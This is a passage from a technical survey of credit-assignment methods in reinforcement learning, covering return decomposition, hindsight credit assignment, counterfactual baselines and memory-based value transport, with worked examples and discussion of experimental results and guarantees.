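Much of the evidence for these methods comes from robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The standard locomotion tasks reward a robot at each step, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. In the episodic version, the experimenters replace every reward with zero until the last step, when the robot receives the sum of the original rewards.

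This set-up favours the regression because the hidden return is, by construction, a sum of per-step rewards, as the regression assumes. Ren and colleagues plotted the learned proxy against the distance covered at each step, for 1,000 sampled steps, and found a high correlation. The model had largely recovered the hidden reward. This is good evidence that the method works on additive returns, but it does not show how well the method would work on a return like the vault's.

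In the 2020 experiments, Gangwani and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Over five runs per method, SAC learned nothing useful from the episodic reward alone, while SAC with IRCR learned faster than every other method on all the tasks. They also varied the delay on two tasks, and SAC did worse as the delay grew. This counts against the suggestion by Wang and colleagues, based on CartPole, that continuous control may be naturally robust to delayed reward.

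The 2020 comparison did not include RUDDER itself. Its "reward regression" baseline used results that other researchers had obtained with a Transformer network, and these were missing for three of the tasks.

Ren and colleagues ran RUDDER, IRCR and two other methods, with 30 runs per method. They report that RRD generally learned faster than all of them and ended with better policies. They attribute RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting a distant return and to its need for fresh episodes from the current policy. RRD can also learn from old episodes, so its lead over RUDDER may come as much from reusing data as from assigning credit better. They published the comparison as learning curves, not as a table of scores.

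Ren and colleagues also tested a version of RRD that subtracts an estimate of the variance penalty, leaving the plain regression loss. The version with the penalty did better in most tasks, so encouraging even credit helped. When they varied K from 1 to 128, larger values, which weaken the penalty, generally did better, though going beyond 64 made a clear difference only in HalfCheetah, the task with the longest average episodes. A little smoothing therefore seems to help, but fully uniform credit loses information about which steps mattered.

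IRCR's rescaled rewards are never negative, so an agent can collect more of them in a longer episode. This suits tasks in which an episode ends early when the robot falls, but it could hurt in tasks the agent should finish quickly. For RRD, Ren and colleagues fitted undiscounted totals but trained the policy with γ = 0.99, so even a perfect fit would not have guaranteed the same best policy.

RRD was also tested on four Atari games, with five runs each and the score withheld until the end of the episode. An episode of Pong can exceed 20,000 steps, which makes sampling a few steps especially useful. RRD did best in three games and IRCR did best in the fourth, RoadRunner, possibly because IRCR does not have to train a reward model on images.

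### Adding knowledge about the task

Later methods narrow down the possible per-step rewards by adding information that the totals do not contain. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal model of how states, actions and hidden rewards produce the return. Its method, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), learns which parts of the state and action affect the hidden reward, and trains the policy on only the relevant parts of the state. The paper reports better results than earlier methods.

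They also prove that the hidden reward function is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it. Such a proof must assume away the cancelling terms, because two reward functions with the same total on every trajectory would produce the same data. The causal model may still help when data is limited by keeping the regression from crediting features that only happened to vary with the return.

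*Latent Reward* (2024) introduces LaRe, a method that gets extra information from a large language model. The language model uses its general knowledge of the task to define several scores for each step, which measure different aspects of performance. A learned function then converts these scores into a proxy reward. The paper includes a proof that removing information irrelevant to the reward improves the reward model and the resulting policy. The benefit depends on the scores covering everything that affects the return, because a regression on them cannot credit anything they omit.

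*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this extra information can matter when data are scarce. It describes a system designed for a health trial due to begin in autumn 2026. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the system decides whether to send a participant a suggestion to be active. Its reward is a weekly survey score for how the participant feels about exercise, so 12 decisions share one reward.

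Experts drew a causal diagram of what might connect a suggestion to the score, including the participant's steps over the next four hours and how pleasant they expect exercise to be. The system describes each decision by a list of features x, some of them measured after the decision, and finds weights η that minimise

Σ_weeks [ Σ_12 decisions xᵀη − R ]² + penalty

R is the weekly reward, and the penalty keeps η close to an estimate from an earlier trial. Each participant has about 20 weights but only one total a week, so for the first few months the data cannot determine the weights without the penalty. Daily measurements pose the same problem on a smaller scale, and another regression divides their values between the morning and afternoon decisions.

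Liu and colleagues tested the design in 200 simulated trials, each with 75 participants over 36 weeks. The simulated participants were modelled on 28 people from the earlier trial. Neither the standard algorithm nor potential-based shaping alone did better than sending suggestions at random. Only the version that combined shaping with redistribution did. Its gain was small when suggestions had weak or moderate effects and clear when they had strong ones.

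None of the five versions used redistribution without shaping, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of redistribution alone from the effect of combining the two. The simulator and the credit model also rely on the same causal diagram. If the diagram is wrong, real participants may respond differently from simulated ones, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Is a total harder to learn from?

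An episode's total reward appears to contain much less information than a reward at every step. Theorists measure how much harder this makes learning by the number of episodes an agent needs to find a good policy, or by its regret, which is the reward it loses during learning compared with always following the best policy. If regret grows sublinearly with the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

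Efroni and colleagues analyse the regret of least-squares methods both when the agent knows how its actions change the state and when it must learn this. For the second, harder case, they combine optimism, which acts on the most favourable estimate the data allow, with Thompson sampling, which acts on a plausible estimate drawn at random. This keeps the computation manageable. The agent does not need to recover the hidden rewards exactly, because the cancelling terms do not affect totals.

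In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) give the agent only a "good" or "bad" label for each episode instead of a total reward. They assume that a model with unknown parameters generates the labels, and give a computationally efficient algorithm with sublinear regret. According to Ren and colleagues, this extends the least-squares results to a logistic model, which passes a score through an S-shaped curve to get the probability of a good label.

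A logistic model whose score is a sum over steps can describe the vault if each open lock scores 1 and the curve rises steeply between 1 and 2. But the agent could not use these scores as rewards. A policy that always opens exactly one lock has an average score of 1. A policy that opens both locks in 40 percent of episodes and neither in the rest averages 0.8, even though it is the only one of the two that ever opens the vault.

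Jia and colleagues compare totals with step-by-step rewards directly. They consider a fixed set of n episodes, all collected by one policy, and fit a reward model r̂ to the totals by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies, up to a constant factor,

| J_r̂(π) − J(π) | ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

The left-hand side is the error in the policy's expected return when r̂ replaces the true reward. H is the number of steps in an episode, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates, that it depends only on the current state and action, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. The vault would violate the second assumption unless the state recorded lock A.

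C(π) measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action to how often the data policy does. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, the data policy chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. If the state shows only the step number, C(π) is 2. Comparing whole trajectories would give a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals might depend on the trajectory ratio, but Jia and colleagues prove that C(π) is enough.

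The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A reward model could be wrong by +3 early in an episode and −3 later and still predict the correct total. But if the errors along two routes into a frequently visited state added up to different amounts, no continuation could cancel both, and some predicted totals would differ from the recorded ones. These sums can therefore vary between routes only at states that are rare in the data, and the new policy visits those states at most C times as often as the data policy did.

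The bound implies that the number of episodes sufficient for a given accuracy grows with H³, so doubling the episode length multiplies that number by eight. Jia and colleagues conclude that totals are no harder to learn from than step rewards "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but in practice such a factor can still require many more episodes. The basic method also needs data that cover all the policies under consideration, because training could end with any of them. A more cautious method, which fits a separate reward model for each policy, needs good coverage only of the best one.

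The result is less reassuring for language models. When a model writes text one token at a time, the state is usually all the text so far, so each state has only one possible history. The ratio for the last step therefore equals the ratio for the whole trajectory, and in the 20-step example C rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of a method that trains language models on preferences between answers.

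*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that a verifier needs fewer examples when it has feedback on each step. It considers n reasoning processes that reach the right answer equally often but differ in which step is unusually likely to go wrong. A verifier with step feedback can find the weak step directly, while one given only whether the final answer is right has to search for it. The paper claims that the verifier without step feedback needs more examples by a factor proportional to n/ln n, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

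This is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial factors, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n. The tasks in the two analyses also differ, since finding the faulty step requires correct credit, while choosing a good policy requires only totals accurate enough to rank the candidates.

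## How do hindsight methods credit an action from what happened later?

Hindsight methods keep the environment's rewards and use what happened later to change only each action's weight in the policy gradient, whereas RUDDER and the regression methods give the agent new rewards to learn from.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues introduced the approach, which they call HCA, in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019). They saw two main problems with existing methods. First, eligibility traces and similar techniques treat closeness in time as a sign of relevance, so a recent action gets more credit than a distant one whether or not it mattered. Second, an episode normally improves the estimates only for the actions the agent took in it.

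### The hindsight ratio

The hindsight distribution h(a | s, y) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state y. HCA divides this by the policy's probability π(a | s). A ratio of 1 means that reaching y gives no information about whether the agent took a. A ratio above 1 means that a made y more likely, and a ratio below 1 means that a made y less likely.

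This follows from Bayes' rule. Let P(y | s) be the probability of reaching y under the policy, and P(y | s, a) the probability if the agent first takes a. The probability of both taking a and reaching y can be written in two ways:

π(a | s) · P(y | s, a) = P(y | s) · h(a | s, y)

Dividing both sides by π(a | s) · P(y | s) gives

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

An action's value is its immediate reward r(s, a) plus each later reward, weighted by the probability of reaching the state that gives it. Replacing P(y | s, a) with the ratio times P(y | s) gives the state-conditional formula, here without discounting:

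Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) · Rₖ ]

Rₖ is the reward k steps later, in state sₖ. The average runs over episodes in which the policy chose the first action, so each episode contributes to the value of every action, including those the agent did not take. (Strictly, h here also depends on the delay k. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a second version that needs only the fact that the agent reached the state at some later time.)

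Suppose the door in the key task is sometimes unlocked. The agent takes the key half the time, and gets through the door with probability 0.8 if it has the key and 0.2 if it does not. A treasure worth 10 lies behind the door. The agent gets through in half of all episodes, and it had the key in 80 percent of those.

| Action | Policy | Chance of getting through | Hindsight probability | Ratio | Action value | Advantage |
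|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8 | +3 |
| Leave the key | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −3 |

Every episode that ends with the treasure counts as 1.6 × 10 = 16 towards the value of taking the key and 0.4 × 10 = 4 towards the value of leaving it, whichever action the agent took. Half of the episodes end with the treasure, so averaging over all episodes gives the correct values, 8 and 2.

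A neural network learns the hindsight distribution by taking an earlier and a later state from the same episode and predicting the action taken in the earlier one. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is easier than modelling the environment, because the network only has to assign probabilities to a few actions rather than predict whole states.

### Conditioning on the return

A second version of HCA replaces the later state with the return z. It credits only the action that the agent took:

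A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)) · z ], averaged over episodes that begin with a

In the example, an agent that takes the key and finds the treasure gets a weight of (1 − 0.5/0.8) × 10 = 3.75. An agent that leaves the key and finds the treasure gets (1 − 0.5/0.2) × 10 = −15. The second agent was lucky, and the update discourages leaving the key even though the agent succeeded. Episodes without the treasure have a weight of zero. The average weight is therefore 0.8 × 3.75 = +3 for taking the key and 0.2 × (−15) = −3 for leaving it, which matches the advantages in the table.

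The theorem behind this formula assumes that every return the policy can produce is possible after every action. Leaving the key gets negative credit only from lucky episodes in which the door opens anyway. If the door never opens without the key, there are no such episodes, and leaving the key gets zero credit instead of negative credit.

The error can also change what the agent learns. Suppose the agent chooses between a box containing 10 and a box containing 9, and picks the first with probability p. Each return reveals which box the agent chose, so the hindsight probability of the chosen action is 1. The weights are then 10(1 − p) for the first box and 9p for the second. At p = 0.9 they are 1 and 8.1, so the update pushes the agent towards the worse box. Training settles where the weights are equal, at p = 10/19, and the agent picks the better box only about 53 percent of the time. The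 formula fails because the two actions have no return in common, even though the hindsight probabilities are correct.

### The first experiments

In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary policy gradient on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs. In the first task, the agent can either take a shortcut to the goal from each state in a chain or move one step along the chain, and every step gives a reward of −1. State-conditional HCA switched to the shortcut sooner than the policy gradient did. The difference was largest when the policy rarely tried the shortcut, because state-conditional HCA could learn about the shortcut from episodes that took the long path.

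In the second task, the agent's first choice leads to a final reward of +1 or −1, but the states in between look identical and give random rewards. State-conditional HCA performed best under this noise. The return-conditional version did about as well as the ordinary policy gradient, because it had to learn how the noise affects the return. The third task has two actions that usually lead to different states, whose noisy rewards average 1 and 2. Both versions outperformed the policy gradient, but only the return-conditional version did when the agent could not tell the two states apart.

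In part of the second experiment, HCA learned the task because its hindsight model was wrong, according to an appendix to the 2019 paper. The agent estimated later rewards from a value function in the identical-looking middle states, where an exact hindsight distribution would give a ratio of 1 and so no useful credit. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that the hindsight network adapted faster than the policy. When the policy favoured the bad action, the network overestimated that action's probability, and multiplying the excess by a negative value discouraged the action. This result therefore does not support the theorem.

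### Using later events to remove luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses hindsight to improve the baseline that a policy-gradient algorithm subtracts from the return. Its example is a girl who plays football badly in a new town but wins because her teammate is excellent. An ordinary baseline uses only what she knew before the game, so it predicts an even chance of winning, and the win reinforces her mistakes. A baseline that includes the teammate's skill, which is clear after the game, would have predicted the win, so her own play would get little credit.

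Their method, called CCA, gives action aₜ the weight

wₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ)

Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and Φₜ is a summary of the episode that can include later events. This is safe only if Φₜ is independent of the action, given the state. A baseline b that meets this condition adds nothing to the gradient on average, because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · b ] = E[b] · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = E[b] · ∇1 = 0

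If b depends on the action, the average of the product no longer splits into these two factors, and the gradient is usually biased. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when b is independent of the action, the gradient is unbiased and the weight varies no more than with an ordinary value function as the baseline.

If Φ reveals the action completely, the baseline predicts the action's full effect, so the weight averages zero for every action and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of learned helplessness.

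A baseline can do more harm when its hindsight information only partly reveals the action. Suppose pressing a button always earns 1, and a jackpot of 10 arrives in half of all episodes whatever the agent does. A bell rings if either or both happen. If the agent presses half the time and the baseline uses the bell, it predicts (1 + 10 + 11)/3 = 7.33 when the bell rings and 0 when it does not. Pressing earns 6 on average and always rings the bell, so its average weight (return minus baseline) is 6 − 7.33 = −1.33. Not pressing earns 5 on average and rings the bell half the time, so its average weight is 5 − 3.67 = +1.33. The agent therefore learns not to press the button, even though pressing always adds 1 to its return.

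Mesnard and colleagues also give a formula for summaries Φ that do depend on the action. It multiplies the baseline by π(a | s) divided by the probability of the action given both s and Φ. This removes the bias as long as Φ never rules out an action the policy could have taken, but the ratio can add noise. Both versions of HCA are special cases of this approach. CCA avoids the ratio by trying to remove all information about the action from Φ.

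Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) trains one network to compute a summary, Φ, of the whole episode and another to predict the action from Φ. The first network is trained so that Φ helps predict the return but doesn't let the second network predict the action any better than the policy's own probabilities do. In practice, Φ usually still contains some information about the action.

The 2020 experiments show the effect of such leaks. In one task, the agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number. Its reward is the negative square of its error plus random noise, and it then receives feedback that mixes the number, its action and the noise. More noise badly hurt the ordinary policy gradient but had little effect on CCA. But at very low noise, CCA performed worse because it attributed part of the agent's own effect to chance. Weakening the penalty for leaks made the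 results much worse.

A second task had a key in the first room, ten apples in the second, and a door worth 1 in the third. Each apple was worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, so the return of an agent that collected every apple could differ by 90 between episodes for reasons unrelated to the key. An ordinary actor-critic, a policy gradient with a learned value function, needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80 percent of the time. CCA learned faster and did better than both versions of HCA. When the apples were always worth 1, CCA and the actor-critic both solved the task, but the HCA versions struggled even to collect apples. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in HCA's learned probabilities caused this. These results are medians of ten runs.

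The hardest test combined up to six tasks in one episode, with rewards from 2 to 100. CCA solved them all within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic had learned only the tasks with large rewards, and HCA had learned almost nothing on the tasks with smaller rewards.

### Why detailed states undo HCA

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, offer another explanation for HCA's poor results: the states it uses contain too much information. Suppose an agent that takes the key half the time later finds a coin worth 5, which would have been there anyway. The state at the coin shows that the agent has the key, so the hindsight probability of having taken it is 1 and the ratio is 2. HCA therefore credits taking the key for the coin. When the agent leaves the key, HCA likewise credits leaving it. These false credits cancel on average, but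 they add the noise that HCA was designed to remove.

Their method, COCOA, calculates a contribution coefficient for each action and each rewarding outcome u:

w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The outcome u can be the later state, as in HCA, but it can also be just the size of the reward. If u is "a reward of 5", and the coin is equally likely with and without the key, then h equals the policy's probability and the coefficient is zero. COCOA multiplies each later reward by its coefficient and updates all the actions:

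Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) Σₖ w(sₜ, a, uₜ₊ₖ) · Rₜ₊ₖ

A separate term credits the action taken with its immediate reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the gradient is unbiased if the coefficients are exact and the earlier state and action don't help predict the reward once u is known.

They also prove that HCA gives no improvement at all in some environments. Suppose each sequence of actions leads to its own state. The later state then reveals every earlier action, so h is 1 for the action taken, aₜ, and 0 for the others. The update for a later reward R becomes

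Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) · ( h(a)/π(a | sₜ) − 1 ) · R = ∇π(aₜ | sₜ)/π(aₜ | sₜ) · R − R · Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ)

The last sum is zero, which leaves ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R. This is the update used by REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which credits every action with all the reward that follows it. The proof covers only deterministic environments where paths never overlap, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that images, continuous measurements and partly hidden states often come close to this condition. A language model's text so far also contains every earlier token, which is a problem for attempts to apply HCA to language models, such as *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

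In a simplified case with one decision and one reward time, Meulemans and colleagues prove that variance is lowest when u is the reward itself. As u includes more detail about the state, variance stays the same or rises, but it never exceeds the variance of REINFORCE.

Their main 2023 experiment, over 30 runs, put the key and the treasure 100 steps apart, with apples of varying value between them. The task was small enough for them to calculate the true gradient and the exact coefficients. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved it almost immediately, about as well as a policy gradient with perfect action values, while HCA barely improved on REINFORCE. Return-conditional HCA also did poorly, because its gradient is biased even with exact hindsight probabilities, as in the two-box example.

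When neural networks learned the coefficients and values, COCOA still needed fewer episodes than the other methods, including the policy gradient with action values. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an action value combines the reward for the treasure with the rewards for all the apples, whereas COCOA can learn that the key doesn't affect the apple rewards. As they increased the distance to the door, COCOA's results stayed fairly stable while the other methods got worse.

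Using the size of the reward to identify an outcome can confuse different outcomes that have the same reward. When the experimenters gave some apples the same value as the treasure, this version of COCOA could no longer distinguish the two and its results got worse. A version that used features from a learned reward model was not affected. The original problem also returns if every state has a unique reward, since the reward then identifies the state. That could easily happen with the MuJoCo robots, whose rewards are real numbers that seldom repeat. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on conditioning on rewards.

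COCOA also helps less when an episode has only one reward. If that reward is either 0 or 1, the hindsight ratio for success equals Q(s, a)/V(s) by Bayes' rule. *TreeHCA* (2026) points out that this ratio ranks the actions in a state by their expected reward. But to estimate it, the network must learn the same information as an action-value function, and there are no other rewards to separate from the one that matters. COCOA's results with apples may therefore overstate its benefit for tasks with a single outcome reward.

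### An unbiased gradient as a guarantee

Hindsight methods leave the reward untouched, so each policy's expected return J is unchanged. Their guarantee is that the estimated gradient ĝ is correct on average:

E[ĝ] = ∇J(θ)

This is also a form of invariance, but unlike return-equivalence, which applies to the decision problem, it applies to the update. Hindsight credits do not have to add up to the return, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists adding up to the return among the properties that COCOA lacks.

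Hindsight methods' guarantees require stricter conditions than RUDDER's. RUDDER corrects for leftover prediction error, so the best policy stays the same however bad its predictions are. HCA and COCOA have no such correction, and their guarantees require exact hindsight probabilities. CCA's guarantee doesn't require an exact value function, but its summary of later events must be independent of the action.

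The hindsight distribution changes with the policy, which is a common source of error. In the example with the unlocked door, 80 percent of the agents that got through had the key when the policy took it half the time. If the policy improves and takes the key 90 percent of the time, but the hindsight network still predicts 80 percent, the ratio is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for taking the key and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for leaving it, so the update discourages taking the key. The correct ratios are 1.08 and 0.27. If the network kept predicting 80 percent, training would hold the policy at 80 percent.

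*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by adding the policy's outputs to the hindsight network's outputs, so that the network only has to learn a correction. In the example, the correction is that an agent with the key is four times as likely to get through the door. This correction gives the right hindsight probability when combined with any current policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that giving the network the policy's outputs as an extra input does not change the distribution it should learn.

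Smaller errors may do little harm. If the network predicted 70 percent instead of 80 under the original policy, the estimated action values would be 7 and 3 instead of 8 and 2, and taking the key would still look better. Meulemans and colleagues found that COCOA's gradient had a better signal-to-noise ratio than those of competing methods even when its coefficients were significantly biased. They expect accurate coefficients to be harder to learn in complex environments with rare rewards, because the network must learn from the current policy's episodes and, if u is the reward, only from the steps that give a reward. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also discusses the difficulty of estimating the hindsight ratio in practice.

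### Replaying an episode with a different action

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) simulate the alternative directly. They train a counterfactual world model, which takes a recorded episode and predicts how it would have gone if the agent had acted differently but the environment's randomness had stayed the same. Suppose an agent takes the key and collects 37 in random coins and 10 at the door, for a total of 47. An ordinary simulation without the key draws new coins and might return 60, which makes the key look harmful. A counterfactual simulation without the key keeps the same coins and returns 37, so the key's effect is the difference of 10.

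Kim and colleagues' algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back, draws several alternative actions from the policy, predicts the return for each and uses these predictions as a baseline. As with CCA, the baseline must be independent of the action the agent took. Recorded data often fit several accounts of how randomness enters the environment, and these can disagree about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They point out that any of these accounts can be used to get an unbiased gradient. The gradient can therefore be right on average even if the credit for a single action rests on a false counterfactual.

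One way to train the model is to use pairs of episodes that a simulator generates with the same randomness, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may not be available in realistic environments. As an alternative, they train an ordinary diffusion world model, which turns random noise into a prediction. They then run the model backwards to find the noise that would have produced the observed result, and forwards again from that noise with a different action. But if the recovered noise contains traces of the original action, the baseline can be biased in the same way as the one that used the bell.

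They prove that, in the worst case, a counterfactual model learned from N pairs can be more accurate than an ordinary model learned from 2N separate steps when the environment's randomness is complex enough or its effects are large enough compared with the action's. They also report better policies in settings where the environment is harder to predict than the effect of an action. Their results do not imply the same benefit where the environment is predictable and the action's effects are complicated.

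*WhatIf* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that handle objects. After an attempt, the system infers the physical conditions that could explain the result and searches for the action that would have worked best under them. The robot's regret is the difference between that action's simulated result and the actual one. A failure with zero regret was unavoidable in those conditions, so the system does not attribute it to the action. It uses these comparisons to train a policy that proposes actions, giving more weight to those that do well in simulation. This training is a regression towards good actions, so the proofs of an unbiased policy gradient do not apply to it.

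Another robotics paper, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shows how hard an exact correction can be over many steps. Unlike HCA, its method uses hindsight to treat an attempt at one instruction as an attempt at another that better describes what the robot did. To compute the exact gradient, the method would take the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two instructions at each step so far and multiply these ratios together. In the paper's data, the median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6 percent of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The method therefore uses only the current step's ratio, which keeps the update usable but makes the correction inexact.

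## How do memory-based methods link a reward to a distant step?

Memory-based methods credit an earlier step when the agent, or a separate model, links it to a later reward. Two of the best-known methods add this credit to the environment's rewards, whereas RUDDER moves the rewards themselves. This difference affects whether the best policy stays the same.

### Sending value back through a memory

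*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2019) introduced Temporal Value Transport (TVT). At each step, the agent compresses the image it sees, its last action and its last reward into a list of numbers, and writes the list to a new row of its memory. The agent is also trained to reconstruct the image from the list, so that the list keeps details that may only become useful later.

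The agent also searches its memory at every step. It compares a search key with the stored rows and reads a weighted average of the closest matches, with weights w that add up to 1. A number called the read strength controls how sharply these weights concentrate on the best matches.

TVT treats a read strength above 2 as a sign that the agent has found something important. If the strength peaks at step t′, TVT raises the reward of each earlier step t:

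rₜ ← rₜ + α · w(t) · V(t′ + 1)

Here V(t′ + 1) is the agent's value estimate just after the read, and α is 0.9. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 at the door and puts all its read weight on the step when it took the key. TVT then adds 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9 to that step's reward, and an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm trains the agent on the modified rewards. TVT adds nothing to the last 1/(1 − γ) steps before the read, because ordinary learning already assigns them credit. The experiments used γ = 0.96, so this window is 25 steps long.

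The agent learns to retrieve memories that help it predict its value or choose an action. Early in training, it picks up the key by chance in a few episodes. At the door, the right action is the same with or without the key, but the expected reward is different, so the agent learns to retrieve its memory of the first room. These memory reads then trigger the transport that teaches it to fetch the key.

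### Apples between the key and the door

In the 2018 experiments, the agent made 15 decisions per second in a simulated 3D world. Most episodes had three phases. In the first, which lasted 5 seconds, the agent could do something useful but unrewarded. It then spent 30 seconds collecting apples in another room. In the last phase, it could earn up to 10 points if it had done the right thing in the first. The apples were worth 5 points each and varied in number, so an agent that collected them all earned 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25. The reward that depended on the first phase was smaller than this random variation in the apple reward.

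In the passive visual-match task, the agent first sees a coloured square and must later pick the same colour from four. The right choice earns 10 and a wrong one earns 1, so guessing earns 3.25 on average. Hung and colleagues' memory agent solved this task without TVT, because it only had to remember what it had seen.

In the active version, the square is somewhere in a two-room maze, and the agent has to find it. Without TVT, the memory agent sometimes saw the square by accident, which brought its score in the last phase to only about 4.5 points. With TVT, it learned to look for the square, and it learned this faster than the agents without TVT did when the apples were worth nothing. It still learned when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds.

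TVT was also the only method that reliably learned to pick up the key in the key-to-door task. But when Hung and colleagues reduced the variation in the apple rewards, agents with little or no discounting and no external memory could learn the task too. These agents did worse as the reward variance rose from 25 to 361. The main difficulty was therefore the noise during the delay rather than the delay itself. These results come from five runs per method.

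TVT can also pass value back in stages. In a five-phase task, the agent needs a key from the first phase to see a coloured square in the third, and must match that square in the fifth. A final reward of 10 can add 9 to the third phase. This raises the third phase's value, which can then add 8.1 to the first. TVT solved this task reliably.

The added value can do harm if the agent retrieves a memory that had no effect on what follows. Hung and colleagues tested this on three tasks that did not require long-term credit assignment. The agent with TVT matched the same agent without it on one task, did slightly worse on another, and learned more slowly and finished lower on the third.

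### Learning what an earlier state contributes

TVT has to wait until the agent reaches the later step, and both steps must be in the same batch of experience. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, avoid this by learning how much a state usually contributes to a later reward. Their model predicts the reward at each step from the current state and all earlier ones:

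rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) · Σₖ<ₜ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ)

The term b(sₜ) is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone, and the contribution c(sₖ) is the part predicted from an earlier state. The gate g(sₜ), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the earlier contributions count at the current step. When the agent touches an apple, b can predict the reward and the gate can stay closed. At the door, the current view may not show whether the agent took the key, so the gate opens and the model has to predict the reward from earlier states.

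Because c depends on only one state, the agent can calculate it as soon as it picks up the key. The training system pays it immediately as a "synthetic return":

r̃ₜ = α · c(sₜ) + β · rₜ

The designer chooses the weights α and β. The agent therefore gets credit for the key before it reaches the door, and even in episodes where it never gets there.

The regression does not determine the size of this credit. A gate of 1 and a contribution of 5 predict the same reward as a gate of 0.5 and a contribution of 10, but the second pair gives the agent twice as much credit for the same key. The regression can also credit either of two earlier states if they always occur together. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that their gate assumes each state contributes to only one later state. They report that the learned contributions were still sensible in practice.

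"Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment" (2021) added synthetic returns to IMPALA, an actor-critic system that trains on experience from many copies of an environment. In one game, the agent had to catch 20 falling balls and received its score only at the end. With synthetic returns, it learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps, while IMPALA alone averaged 13 after 200 million. Synthetic returns also solved a small key-to-door task in which 60 steps of collecting apples separated the key from the door. Each of these results comes from four runs.

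Raposo and colleagues' most prominent result was on the Atari game Skiing, where the player learns only at the end how many gates it missed. IMPALA with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while IMPALA alone failed to learn. The best run of Agent57, the previous record holder, had needed 43.5 billion steps. Raposo and colleagues describe this as a 25-fold improvement.

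That comparison uses the best four of 40 runs from a random search over training settings. Running all 40 for 1.5 billion steps each would have taken 60 billion steps, more than Agent57's best run took, although Raposo and colleagues stopped the less promising runs early. They also found large differences between runs with nearly the same settings. The result shows that synthetic returns can solve Skiing quickly, but not reliably in a single training run.

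The Skiing agent also used β = 0, so it trained only on its synthetic returns, not the game's score. The learned contributions were then a pure proxy reward, with no correction if they were wrong.

### Attention turned into shaping

Ferret, Marinier and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, also look for links between a reward and earlier steps, but deliver the credit as potential-based shaping. Their method, SECRET, trains a Transformer on saved episodes to predict whether each reward is positive, negative or zero. To make each prediction, the network gives the current and earlier steps attention weights that add up to 1.

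Looking back helps the network only if the current observation lacks the information it needs. Ferret and colleagues therefore show it only the 3 × 3 squares around the agent in their grid world. TVT probably has a similar limitation. If the screen showed whether the agent was carrying the key, the agent would gain little from searching its memory at the door.

When the network correctly predicts a non-zero reward, SECRET divides that reward among the steps in proportion to their attention weights. It then gives each state a potential Φ(s) equal to the average credit across all saved episodes for actions that led into that state. While the agent trains, it receives the usual shaping reward for each change in potential.

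Suppose half of the saved episodes include the key, and the network gives the key all the credit for a reward of 10. The state just after taking the key then has a potential of 5. Without discounting, the agent gains 5 when it enters that state and loses 5 when it leaves it, so taking the key earns an immediate bonus but doesn't change the episode's total reward.

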